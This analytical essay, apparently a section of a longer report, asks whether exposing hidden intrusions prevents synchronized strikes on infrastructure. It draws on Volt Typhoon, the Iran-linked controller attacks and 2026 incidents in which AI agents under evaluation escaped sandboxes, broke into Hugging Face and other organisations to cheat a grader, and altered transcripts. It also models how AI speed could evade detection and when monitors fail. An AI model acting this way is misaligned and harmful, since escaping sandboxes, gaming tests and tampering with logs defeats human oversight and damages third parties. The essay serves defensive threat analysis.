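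## When a discovery prevents a strike and when it does not

Linking several intrusions to one operator exposes a campaign but does not by itself stop it. To prevent the strike, someone must also work out that the operator wants to disrupt services, and the owners of many separate networks must remove the intruder before a date that none of them knows. The argument's last two premises, that a discovery exposes the plan and that exposure prevents the strike, omit most of this work.

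### From an alert to eviction

A discovery prevents a strike only if defenders complete five steps in time.

1. A monitoring system or an attentive employee raises an alert.
2. Staff recognize that the alert points to an intrusion.
3. Investigators link the intrusion to others.
4. Somebody concludes that the intruder is preparing to disrupt services.
5. Operators evict the intruder from enough networks to spoil the strike.

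Defenders have often made little progress early on. In Ukraine and Poland, intruders left traces for months before the strikes, but no one stopped them. The SolarWinds campaign was exposed five months after Volexity's discovery.

Preparation for disruption is hard to recognize because spies and saboteurs need much the same access at first. An intruder who reads a water company's email may want to steal information or to stop the pumps six months later. A defender who assumes espionage will probably investigate what the intruder took, and has no particular reason to warn organizations in other sectors, such as the local bank.

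### How a weak link changes the estimate

Let *q* be the chance that any one discovery exposes the campaign, and let Λ again be the expected number of discoveries. If discoveries are independent, the expected number that expose the campaign is *q*Λ, and the chance that none of them does is *e*^(−*q*Λ). Therefore

chance of exposure = 1 − *e*^(−*q*Λ).

For sixteen networks held for 180 days, with a median dwell time of 122 days, Λ is 16.4, so discovery is practically certain. If one discovery in twenty exposes the campaign, *q*Λ is 0.82 and the chance of exposure is about 56 percent.

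That figure is somewhat too high because Λ is calculated for an intruder who returns after every discovery. The last column of the table is calculated for an intruder who never returns.

| Chance that a discovery exposes the campaign (*q*) | Chance of exposure if the intruder always returns | Chance of exposure if the intruder never returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 10% |
| 5% | 56% | 41% |
| 20% | 96% | 89% |
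| 50% | 99.97% | 99.8% |

A large plan is risky for the attacker even if defenders rarely link intrusions. In the middle case, with 50 networks held for 180 days, Λ is about 51, and a *q* of 1.4 percent is enough for an even chance of exposure. An attacker who relies on a cascade faces little risk from such defenders. In the low case, with ten networks held for 14 days, Λ is only 0.8, and a *q* of 5 percent gives a 4 percent chance of exposure.

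Exposure also has to come early enough. If operators need 60 days to evict the intruder, only discoveries in the first 120 of the 180 days can help them. With a *q* of 5 percent and an intruder who always returns, the chance of exposure in time falls from 56 to 42 percent.

A shared cause affects the chance of exposure less than it affected the chance of no discovery. If the detection rates share a factor with a variance of 1, the chance of exposure falls from 56 to 45 percent. But intrusions with a shared cause are easier to link, which raises *q* and could easily outweigh that reduction.

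The formula treats *q* as fixed, although investigators usually link intrusions by comparing one with another. Ten discoveries make 45 pairs to compare. If each pair has an independent 2 percent chance of revealing the connection, the chance that at least one does is 60 percent. Twenty discoveries make 190 pairs, and the chance rises to 98 percent. Comparing all the pairs requires somebody to receive all the reports, and no comparison is possible if each company keeps its own discovery private.

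The later steps reduce the chance of prevention further. Suppose there is a 56 percent chance of exposure, a 70 percent chance that officials then recognize preparation for disruption, and a 50 percent chance that operators evict the intruder from enough networks in time. The chance of preventing the strike is 0.56 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 20 percent. The inputs are invented, but they illustrate that a strike can remain likely even when discovery is nearly certain.

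Having many targets also makes it harder to evict the intruder from all of them. If each of sixteen operators independently has a 90 percent chance of removing the intruder before the strike, the chance that all of them succeed is only 19 percent. A strike that needs at least four networks would still probably be prevented, because the attacker would have just a 7 percent chance of keeping that many. If each operator's chance is 50 percent, however, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of keeping at least four. Whether exposure prevents a strike therefore depends heavily on how good ordinary operators are at eviction and how many footholds the attacker needs.

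### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is the best-documented case of apparent pre-positioning across several sectors. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a February 2024 joint advisory from CISA, NSA and the FBI, confirms intrusions at communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater organizations. The victims were in the continental United States and elsewhere, including Guam. The agencies saw signs that the group had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

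The agencies and their industry partners first disclosed the group's activity in May 2023. The oldest footholds must date from early 2019 or before, so the group had been inside some networks for at least four years by then. The agencies later determined that the activity was part of a broader campaign, and by February 2024 they had "high confidence" that the group was positioning itself to disrupt OT.

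They reached this conclusion partly because the group did not behave like spies. Its targets made little sense for traditional espionage, it did very little once it had working accounts, and security firms reported that it explored networks without copying data from them. Such evidence takes time to accumulate, because defenders can tell that an intruder is waiting only after they have seen it do little with its access for some time.

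The group had entered far more networks than it was known to be able to disrupt. Most of the confirmed intrusions were in office networks. In one case the intruders had reached a control system and could have moved to a second. The agencies say the group could also have reached operational technology in some other cases, but they don't give a count, so nobody outside the investigation can say how large a strike it could have carried out.

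The government also acted against the network of hijacked home and office routers that the group used. Nextgov's *Chinese hackers embedded in U.S. networks for years* reports that the FBI announced this operation about a week before the February advisory, and that American officials detected the hacking through surveillance of foreign targets. An FBI official would not confirm that such surveillance played a part in the router operation. If it did, defenders found part of the footprint without relying on the victims' own monitoring. A Chinese embassy spokesperson denied the hacking.

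Eviction has worked in at least one network. ITPro's *300 days under the radar* reports that the group stayed inside LELWD, a small American electricity and water utility, for about 300 days. After discovering the intrusion, the utility changed its network layout to remove any access the intruders might still have had. At the espionage median, a foothold has about an 18 percent chance of lasting 300 days, so this intrusion was long but not extraordinary.

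Officials and researchers disagree about how much access remains. At a 2025 conference, NSA and FBI officials reported success against some of China's campaigns, according to The Record. TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure* quotes Kristina Walter, who directed the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. She said the intruders had wanted to stay quietly in American networks for a very long time so that they could disrupt those networks if needed, and that "they really failed."

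Rob Lee, the chief executive of the industrial security firm Dragos, gave a much less reassuring account in February 2026. In The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, he says Volt Typhoon is still getting into American infrastructure and that there are compromised sites "we will never find." He thinks several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the group, but many water utilities will never be able to. Dragos also describes a separate group that breaks into utilities and hands the access to Volt Typhoon. If that is right, removing Volt Typhoon from one network doesn't stop it from being given access to others.

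The two accounts partly concern different things. Volt Typhoon clearly lost the secrecy of its campaign, a large part of what Walter said it wanted. Lee is talking about individual footholds, many of which could survive even though the campaign is public. Dragos sells protection for industrial networks, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, and the NSA has a reason to report success. But later evidence favors Lee on the narrower question of whether the group is still active. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports that CISA and its foreign partners were still warning in April about Volt Typhoon's use of hijacked devices.

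Volt Typhoon therefore supports the weak conclusion that defenders will detect at least one of many intrusions, and counts against the strong conclusion that they will recognize the preparation and stop it. Defenders recognized the preparation, publicized it and acted against it, yet nearly three years after the first disclosure they could not establish that the intruder was gone. Officials told The Record that any count of the victims was likely to be an underestimate.

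The agencies think Volt Typhoon was preparing for a crisis or war with the United States. Without such a crisis, the absence of a strike doesn't show that exposure prevented one. The case also can't show what share of campaigns defenders expose, because we know about Volt Typhoon only through its exposure, and a similar campaign that nobody has exposed would not appear in any record.

### The August 2026 seizure

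Authorities can also act against the systems an attacker works from. On 26 August 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains behind two platforms, QScan and QTRouter. QTFY, a state-sponsored group employed by a Chinese company, had created and operated both. The group's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Department of Energy and the Senate.

In *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, Uren (2026) explains that QScan looked for weaknesses in target networks and QTRouter carried the attackers' traffic through hijacked devices. The seizure was the third American action since December 2023 against networks of hijacked devices that supported Chinese state hacking. Uren gives dates showing how long each network had been running.

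| Network | In use since at least | Disrupted | Known time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV, used by Volt Typhoon | February 2022 | December 2023 | 22 months |
| Raptor Train | May 2020 | September 2024 | 52 months |
| QScan and QTRouter | Unclear | August 2026 | Unclear |

Both known periods are far longer than the 180 days in the middle case. The age of the third network is uncertain, but QTFY has supported the Chinese government since at least 2018, and the internet company Lumen had tracked the network for a year before the seizure. An attacker with a six-month plan could have prepared and struck within that year. Some of the delay in disrupting the network may have been deliberate, since investigators learn more by watching a network than by shutting it down immediately.

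Seizing a shared platform can hamper many intrusions at once, but it does not remove intruders from networks they have already entered. QScan also fed a database of nearly ten years of scans, which its users could search for targets whenever someone discovered a new flaw. Losing the domains would not by itself erase those records. An attacker with such a database could delay entering most of the targets until late in the plan, which would reduce the network-days it requires.

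The attackers also rebuild. Uren notes that a sister network of KV has more than doubled in size since the 2023 disruption. On 8 October 2026, six weeks after the QScan seizure, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized two more tools, Microscan and FishHub, which hackers had used against critical infrastructure. Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign* quotes a former White House cyber official who thinks China is "doubling down." However, these operations are mostly evidence about espionage, and a spy can tolerate interruptions that would ruin a strike planned for a particular day.

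### The Iran-linked campaign

An Iran-linked campaign against water and energy companies shows that a public warning can come after disruption has begun when the attacker hardly needs to hide inside the targets. The group, which researchers call CyberAv3ngers, attacks programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. It compromised at least 75 devices in a campaign that began in November 2023, according to the FBI, CISA and NSA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The agencies first issued that advisory on 7 April 2026, after an Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting controllers in the water, energy and government sectors since at least March.

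Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) traces the group's progress from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls. According to IntelFusions' summary, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), Unit 42 identified more than 65 rented servers. The group had leased some of them more than two years before the April advisory. On 24 November 2025, 134 days before the advisory, nine of the servers probed 16 organizations in one coordinated sweep.

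The preparation left many traces, but most of the known ones were outside the victims' networks. Because the controllers were directly reachable from the internet, the group could spend two years building up its servers while accumulating very few network-days inside utilities. A calculation based on dwell time in the victims' networks would miss nearly all of this preparation. The servers could have exposed the group earlier. Unit 42 dates the group's control of one server to January 2024, but the agencies' list associates that server with the group only in July 2026.

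The campaign continued after the agencies published the servers' addresses. The agencies listed eight addresses in April, and their July update still gives March as the last month the group used any of them. If those dates are right, blocking the addresses in April came too late, although operators could still search old logs for them. The July update lists thirteen more addresses, seven of which the group began using in May or later.

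The group also remained active after the July update. The Hacker News links it to an October attack on refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets. The activity that Unit 42 studied ran from February 2025 to August 2026, so it began long before the April advisory and continued after it, although *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) describes the water and energy attacks as a new campaign.

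This is good evidence that discovery doesn't reliably stop an attacker who can find new unprotected devices. It is weaker evidence about a synchronized strike, because the agencies report operational disruption and financial loss at only some victims, and attacking exposed controllers one after another is much easier than disabling a whole sector on one day. The April warning came after the disruption had begun, so it could not have prevented the first attacks.

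### Does exposure lead to an adequate response?

One view is that exposing a plan spoils it. Once operators know what to look for, they can repair the flaws the intruder used, hunt for footholds and rehearse running equipment by hand. Even incomplete hunting hurts a planner who needs access to many networks on the same day, because the planner can no longer tell which footholds will still work or which ones defenders are watching. Preparing for outages helps even when defenders fail to evict the intruder, as the quick manual restoration in Ukraine showed.

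The opposite view is that people often receive a clear warning and do too little. Writers on AI governance discuss this problem in terms of warning shots, events that cause limited harm and might prompt action against a much larger one. An analysis by advocates of halting frontier AI development proposes that, to succeed, a warning shot has to come early enough, be sudden and surprising, and make a strong impression. People also have to attribute it to the right cause, direct their hostility at that cause, and have a suitable response available.

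The discovery of a hidden foothold meets few of these conditions. Nothing has broken, so the public sees little. Advisories come out over several years, which gives people time to get used to the news, and experts have predicted such intrusions for decades. The accused government denies responsibility. By contrast, the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, caused shortages that drivers noticed immediately, even though it never touched the pipeline's control systems. The analysis compares the Colonial Pipeline attack with those on Ukraine's grid, which were more sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security field.

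However, the analysis concerns warnings that lead to restraints on AI development, and its writers worry that a cyberattack on infrastructure would lead to more spending on defense instead. If the goal is to prevent a synchronized strike, that spending would be a success, so their pessimism about restraints on AI doesn't carry over directly to network security. Their example of COVID-19 is more relevant because it concerns preparedness itself. The pandemic caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and governments have still done surprisingly little to prepare for another one.

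The pessimists' best evidence comes from the American water sector. Uren notes that CISA's advice after the Iranian attacks was basic: take the devices off the open internet, use strong passwords and limit who can connect. He argues that many small water utilities lack the staff and money to do even this. A six-month federal pilot program in Texas will look for weaknesses and test tools but will not fund repairs. In *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, Jones (2026) reports growing support for minimum security standards, more funding and better sharing of intelligence, which suggests that disruption creates pressure that earlier warnings did not.

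The response probably depends more on the operator than on the warning. If Lee is right about the largest electricity companies, an exposed intruder could lose access to the targets that matter most for a cascade but keep footholds in hundreds of small water utilities. The intruder could still cause serious local harm but could no longer strike several sectors at once. This is encouraging for large countries with a few capable grid operators, but it assumes that those operators look for intruders before the strike date.

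### Could exposure trigger an early strike?

An attacker who learns that its intrusions have been exposed may use its footholds before it loses them. Axelrod and Iliev's model supports this worry, because exposure makes access less likely to last, and the attacker should then strike at lower stakes than it otherwise would.

An early strike would usually be smaller. Suppose an intruder enters sixteen networks at a steady pace over 180 days and loses access to each one when defenders discover the intrusion. At the espionage rate, the intruder would hold about ten networks on the planned date but only about six on day 90. The intruder might not be ready to attack the most recently entered of these, having had little time to learn how their equipment works. Exposure halfway through would therefore save several networks, even if it provoked an immediate attack.

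The model assumes that using the access always brings some benefit, so it leaves out an important reason to wait. A state that disrupts another country's power and water in peacetime risks retaliation and possibly war, which may be much worse than losing its footholds. This could explain why no known strike followed the exposure of Volt Typhoon in May 2023. Exposure during a crisis is more dangerous because the attacker may already be close to deciding that a strike is worth the consequences. An attacker that doesn't fear retaliation would have less reason to wait in either situation.

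No public case clearly shows an attacker striking early because defenders exposed its plan. The Iran-linked group kept attacking after the FBI, CISA and NSA published their April advisory, but the disruption had begun before then, and the agencies attribute the escalation to the hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel. The lack of a clear case is only modestly reassuring, because defenders have exposed so few plans of this kind.

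Defenders can reduce the risk by preparing evictions quietly and carrying them out together. The United States disrupted Volt Typhoon's router network in December 2023 but didn't announce the operation until shortly before the February advisory. During such a delay, victims whom the agencies haven't identified don't know that they should search for the intruder. Delaying a public warning makes sense when investigators already know most of the affected networks and can reach their operators privately. Investigators did not know how many victims Volt Typhoon had, so a public warning was probably worth the risk of alerting the intruder.

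## What changes when the intruder is an AI system

The published dwell times come almost entirely from human intruders. People sleep, wait for colleagues and can study only so many networks at a time, while an AI system can run continuously and in many copies. If it can do in hours the preparation that takes people months, it has to stay hidden for far fewer network-days, and discovery may no longer be nearly certain. How much speed helps depends on whether intruders are detected because of how long they stay in a network or because of what they do there.

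### Detection per day and per action

The detection rate in the earlier calculations is a chance per day, which we can call *r*. Discovery might instead depend on a chance per action, *s*, where an action is any single step the intruder takes, such as running a command. An intruder who sits idle for a month runs a month's risk at the first rate and none at the second. For a plan with *D* network-days and *A* actions in total,

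chance of no discovery = *e*^(−*rD* − *sA*).

Suppose the plan requires 50 networks, and the attacker prepares them all in parallel with 1,000 actions in each. At 50 actions a day in each network, people need 20 days, or 1,000 network-days in total. At 5,000 actions a day in each network, AI agents need about five hours, or 10 network-days. The table starts from the 122-day median for espionage and sets the rates so that people face the same risk in every row.

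| What discovery depends on | People's chance of no discovery | AI agents' chance of no discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Days only | 0.3% | 94% |
| Days and actions equally, for people | 0.3% | 6% |
| Actions only | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Working faster makes a nearly hopeless plan fairly safe if the risk of detection depends only on how many days the attacker takes, but it makes no difference if the risk depends only on how many actions the attacker takes. In the middle row, where both matter, working a hundred times faster removes almost all the risk from days but none of the risk from actions, so defenders still discover the attacker 94 percent of the time.

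AI agents may also need more actions than people to do the same job, because they try many things that fail. If they need three times as many, and the risk of discovery depends only on the number of actions, their chance of going undiscovered drops to about 4 in 100 million.

Speed also helps in a way the formula leaves out. Even if an action raises an alert at once, somebody has to read it, and an attacker who strikes five hours after entry may finish before anyone does. This works only if all the networks are ready within the same few hours. The 2023 workload estimate for a major operation by 100 unsupervised agents was 20 hours, but it counted only labor, not the time an attacker might spend waiting for the grid to become fragile.

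Some criminals already work at this pace. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, probably motivated by money, whose AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. But stealing credentials takes much less knowledge of a target than stopping its pumps.

To separate the detection rate per day from the rate per action, researchers would need intrusions in which time and activity vary independently. A red team could take the same steps over two days at some companies and over two months at others. If defenders found the slow intrusions more often, that would show that time spent in the network affects detection, while equal rates would point to the number of actions instead.

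The evidence from human intruders is mixed. Volt Typhoon did very little in networks where it lasted for years, and the daily rate of discovery in Mandiant's data falls steeply after the first week, by which time many intruders have presumably finished exploring. Both facts are consistent with detection risk coming mainly from the intruder's actions. But CISA's red team took control of a federal agency's main network and went unnoticed for about five months, so the risk per action can be very low. None of these cases has a public count of the intruder's actions, whereas AI developers can often count their models' actions.

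### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the test.

Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day, and about 12,700 of the actions fall on the last three days, when the models were inside Hugging Face's systems. They spent roughly two and a half days there, according to a passage of the timeline reproduced in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

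Investigators from the evaluation organization METR and the safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages they were not supposed to be able to send, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A statistic based on days would not distinguish these 700 agents working in parallel from one idle spy who stayed for the same two and a half days.

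Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses language models to sort security alerts, and that a combination of signals revealed the attack. noze adds that several monitoring systems had raised alerts but nobody escalated them, so the alerts were not connected while the attack was running. Both accounts can be right if the company connected the alerts late. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

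If the chance of discovery depended only on time and followed the espionage rate, with a median of 122 days, there would be only a 1.4 percent chance of discovery within two and a half days. Two plausible explanations for the quick discovery are that the models' activity gave them away or that Hugging Face watches its systems much more closely than most victims of espionage do.

The estimated rate of one discovery per 12,700 actions is extremely uncertain because it rests on a single case. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 500,000. Over the 50,000 actions in the earlier example, the attacker's chance of avoiding discovery could be anywhere from practically zero to about 90 percent.

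The developer was slower than the victim. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A first alert leads OpenAI's staff to a test, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff take a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11 to 13 July | The models are inside Hugging Face |
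| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 19 July | A third alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the intrusion |

OpenAI's staff investigated both early alerts but treated them as internal problems. They connected them to Hugging Face only after finding some of its credentials among files the agents had used. By the time they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. The two companies then compared their findings and learned that they had been investigating the same incident separately.

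### Intrusions that the victims missed

OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, and two days later Anthropic started searching the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Within a day of starting, the company had found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations, with the first intrusion in April. The models were told during the tests that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them some.

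By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest intrusion happened at least twelve weeks before Anthropic's search.

In one incident, a Claude model uploaded a harmful software package to PyPI, a public library of code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into the company's systems. Removing the package did not stop the intrusion or reveal it to Anthropic.

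In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that the July review had left out. The incident dated from January, so at least six months had passed before anyone at Anthropic learned of it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity.

Each run lasted only about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the six runs behind the first three incidents add up to at most eight and a half days. Even at the 8.2 percent daily detection rate that Mandiant's figures imply for the first week, there was about an even chance that no victim would notice anything in that time. The victims' failure to notice is therefore weak evidence that AI intruders are hard to find. Their failure to find the traces in the following weeks is more informative, and it fits the view that an intrusion is much less likely to be discovered once the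 activity stops. But because the runs had ended, there was less to find than in a network where an intruder is still waiting.

Google and Meta had similar incidents. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May and stopped when it recognized the companies as real. Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test, had also worked on Anthropic's tests and notified the affected AI companies in late July. Google confirmed the incidents in September and said it had contacted the three companies, but Sabin doesn't say whether they had already noticed the intrusions. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta had confirmed its incident and was still investigating. Neither report helps establish how often victims notice such intrusions.

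This leaves three organizations whose awareness is on record. One noticed and two did not, which is far too few cases to estimate a detection rate. ComplexDiscovery also points out that controls failed at different points in different companies' incidents, another reason not to pool the incidents.

The incidents still have an advantage over dwell-time data, because a developer's records can reveal intrusions that no victim found. However, the records are imperfect, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made small alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors read.

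A more serious limitation is that none of these models was trying to hold access for months. According to Anthropic, Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were trying to fool an automated grader and that most of their actions at Hugging Face failed. A system preparing a synchronized strike could behave very differently.

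### When one company can see every intrusion

Victims usually see only their own networks, but the company that runs an AI model can see requests concerning every victim. In September 2025, attackers used Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, against 30 organizations around the world. CircleID reports that only a handful of the intrusions succeeded and that 80 to 90 percent of the work took place without direct human control. Anthropic linked the campaign to China. It noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and announced the campaign in November (Fortune, 2025).

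The argument's fifth premise is that a discovery exposes the plan. When the intrusions all run through one AI provider, this can happen almost immediately, because if the provider catches a user attacking one company, it can search that user's other requests for more targets.

Speed also helps the attacker less when one provider can observe the whole campaign. The attacker's agents may spend only five hours in each network, but they still have to send all their requests to the provider. If the provider has a 50 percent chance of spotting and stopping the campaign in time, the attacker's overall chance of success halves, even if no victim can detect anything.

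This protection works only if the provider checks its records. OpenAI and Anthropic both had records of their models' actions, yet Hugging Face found its intruder before OpenAI did, and Anthropic found its first three incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, which took a day. Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught these intrusions. Its new live monitors reliably caught such behavior, but a set of monitors that review models' reasoning afterward would have missed the PyPI case, the one Anthropic considers most worrying.

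When the attacker runs a model on its own computers, no provider can monitor the work. Hugging Face used a model this way for defense when it analyzed the attack with GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and noted that none of the sensitive data left its own systems. Several providers might also each see only part of a campaign, and would then have to compare their records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did.

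The safeguard therefore depends on who can run models good enough for the attack. If only a few companies can, they can watch for preparation against every sector at once. If equally capable models can be downloaded, defenders must again rely on the victims and on traces elsewhere.

### A test network without defenders

AI developers often test their models' hacking skills on simulated networks. Suppose a model compromised a well-secured one on every attempt, without human help, for $200 each time.

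If real networks were no harder, attacking the 50 networks in the middle case would cost about $10,000 in computing. An attacker would no longer need a large skilled staff to prepare many networks in parallel, and the argument from slow preparation would be much weaker.

If nobody in the test was trying to catch the model, the result shows only that the model can get in. It doesn't measure how many of the model's actions would have raised an alert, how soon a person would have recognized an intrusion, or whether the model could have kept its access after defenders responded.

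Adding defenders would make such a test far more useful for estimating the danger of a synchronized strike. The testers could record how long the model worked and how many actions it took before the defenders discovered it, then repeat the test with the model working at different speeds. They could also measure how reliably the defenders find a model that stays in the network for several weeks, since a model that can enter a network may not be able to remain there unnoticed.

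### Premature attempts by weaker systems

Some writers expect less capable AI systems to spoil the plans of more capable ones. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) imagines a thousand AI systems secretly planning to attack humanity. Each needs ten years to prepare, and their estimates of that time average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The most overconfident system attacks first, typically after about four years, and its failure alerts everyone.

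Reducing the number of systems helps the attackers less than one might expect. With ten, the first attack typically comes after seven and a half years and is still almost always premature. If each of *n* independent estimates is equally likely to be too short or too long, the chance that none is too short is 2^(−*n*), which is about one in a thousand for ten systems and one in eight for three.

This argument assumes that the estimates are independent, as the earlier calculations assumed for discoveries. A thousand copies of one model have the same training, so they would probably misjudge their readiness in similar ways. Their estimates might be equivalent to only a few independent ones, which would make a well-prepared first attack much more likely.

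titotal considers other objections. A system might improve so fast that no weaker one has time to fail first, or it might wait until it is almost certain to win. A clumsy early attack might also persuade people that the threat is small. titotal replies to the second objection that waiting is risky too, because people may discover or replace the system in the meantime. For a synchronized strike this reply is strong, since every week of waiting gives defenders more chances to find the footholds if discovery depends on days.

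The incidents of 2026 suggest that a failure can put others on alert. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records within two days and then tighten its monitoring and the controls on its test environments. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last.

But the response took place mainly at AI companies. A water utility that read about Hugging Face learned little about whether its own network had an intruder. Premature attempts would protect essential services better if they targeted those services, or if developers' investigations produced indicators that utilities could use. The models in these incidents were also trying to complete tests, so the incidents don't show how often a system with a plan of its own would act too soon.

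### AI on the defenders' side

AI also helps defenders. Hugging Face used language models to sort alerts and AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company estimates that the reconstruction took hours instead of the usual days. This speed matters in a synchronized strike because investigators need to know what to search for before they can warn other targets.

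Hugging Face first tried commercial models, including Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their safeguards unexpectedly blocked much of the work because it involved real attack material. The company then turned to a model it could run itself. It advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need one, which a large bank can do more easily than a small water utility.

Anthropic's wider search shows how much material AI can help people examine. A first automated pass over the 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again, but we don't know how many subtler ones it might have missed. The first review missed the January case because nobody had included the right records, so searching the same records faster would not have helped.

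Hugging Face says that AI agents increase the number of routes an attacker can try and the amount of evidence defenders have to interpret. AI also gives defenders better tools for interpreting that evidence. Even a failed attempt can leave a trace. More traces give defenders more chances to discover the intrusion if they can process them all, but may make the important ones harder to find if they can't.

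If the chance of discovery depends on how many days the attacker holds access, the attacker's odds depend on the ratio of holding time to dwell time. With a median dwell time of 122 days, an attacker who needs 50 networks has an even chance of avoiding discovery in all of them if the holding time is about 2.4 days. Preparing ten times faster than humans would cut the holding time from 180 days to 18, but the chance would still be only 0.6 percent. If defenders used AI to reduce the median dwell time to 14 days, the attacker would need a holding time of less than seven hours for an even chance.

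Small utilities have the least money for monitoring, so they are likely to be the last to adopt these tools. Their delay matters most if attackers can choose among thousands of such utilities.

### Systems unlike any past intruder

A future AI system might be much harder to detect than any intruder on record. Under the earlier model of shared skill, a system holding 50 networks for 180 days (the middle case) would have an even chance of escaping discovery only if it were about 74 times as hard to find as a typical spy in every network. On the earlier assumptions, the SolarWinds intruders were roughly 14 times as hard to find as a typical spy, so the system would have to be about five times as hard to find as they were. In the high case, with 1,000 networks held for a year, it would have to be about 3,000 times as hard to find as a typical spy.

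Past data can't rule out a factor of 74, because the firms measured dwell times only for the intruders of that period. A system that understood a network better than the network's own staff might leave little that looked unusual. People who expect such systems soon have good reason not to rely on a 122-day median.

Greater capability doesn't necessarily make an intruder quieter. The models at Hugging Face were among the most capable of their time, and they tried thousands of things that failed. They had little reason to be quiet, so we don't know how much quieter they could have been. Their success is better evidence that they could get in than that they could stay hidden.

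A capable system would also have difficulty judging how likely it was to be detected. titotal notes that a planner can't know many of the relevant facts without extensive experiments, which risk exposure. Practice on simulated networks would help, but a simulation may not reproduce the monitoring at a particular bank or the habits of its staff. The system might therefore have a good chance of staying hidden everywhere without knowing it, and that uncertainty would discourage a cautious attacker but not a reckless one.

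Treating the detection rate as uncertain is more sensible than assuming it is zero. If an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that defenders cannot detect the system at all, the overall chance of no discovery is at least 10 percent. More dwell-time statistics from human intruders would do little to show whether the analyst's estimate is right.

### Looking for traces outside the victims' networks

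If an AI system leaves few traces inside its targets, defenders can look for traces elsewhere. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose using open-source intelligence (information that anyone can lawfully obtain) to detect AI systems outside human control. They interviewed 14 specialists and identified twelve kinds of observable trace.

They prioritize three kinds of evidence. Users sometimes publish conversations in which an AI system behaved deceptively, and researchers can collect these. Public internet records may show a system making unexpected connections or copying itself elsewhere. Analysts can compare what a system tells its operators with what it does.

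Within the second kind, Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to inference providers, the companies that run models for others, the most reliable place to look. An AI agent that depends on a hosted model must keep contacting it to work. Watching that traffic could reveal an unauthorized agent even if the victims had noticed nothing. The twelve traces also include continuous activity at a pace no person could sustain, but Bollinger and colleagues consider it of little use for detection.

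These methods are limited because many of the most informative records belong to private companies, and outsiders can see less as agents move from hosted services to local computers. Bollinger and colleagues think open sources can reveal anomalies and help justify access to private records, but cannot by themselves detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They recommend an international monitoring body that is independent of AI developers and funded from outside the industry.

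They published in June 2026 and noted that no real incident had yet tested their methods. The Hugging Face intrusion, about two weeks later, would have been a hard test. OpenAI was running the models itself, so no separate inference provider could have noticed them. Outsiders could have seen some of the activity on public websites, but the investigators used private records to connect it to OpenAI.

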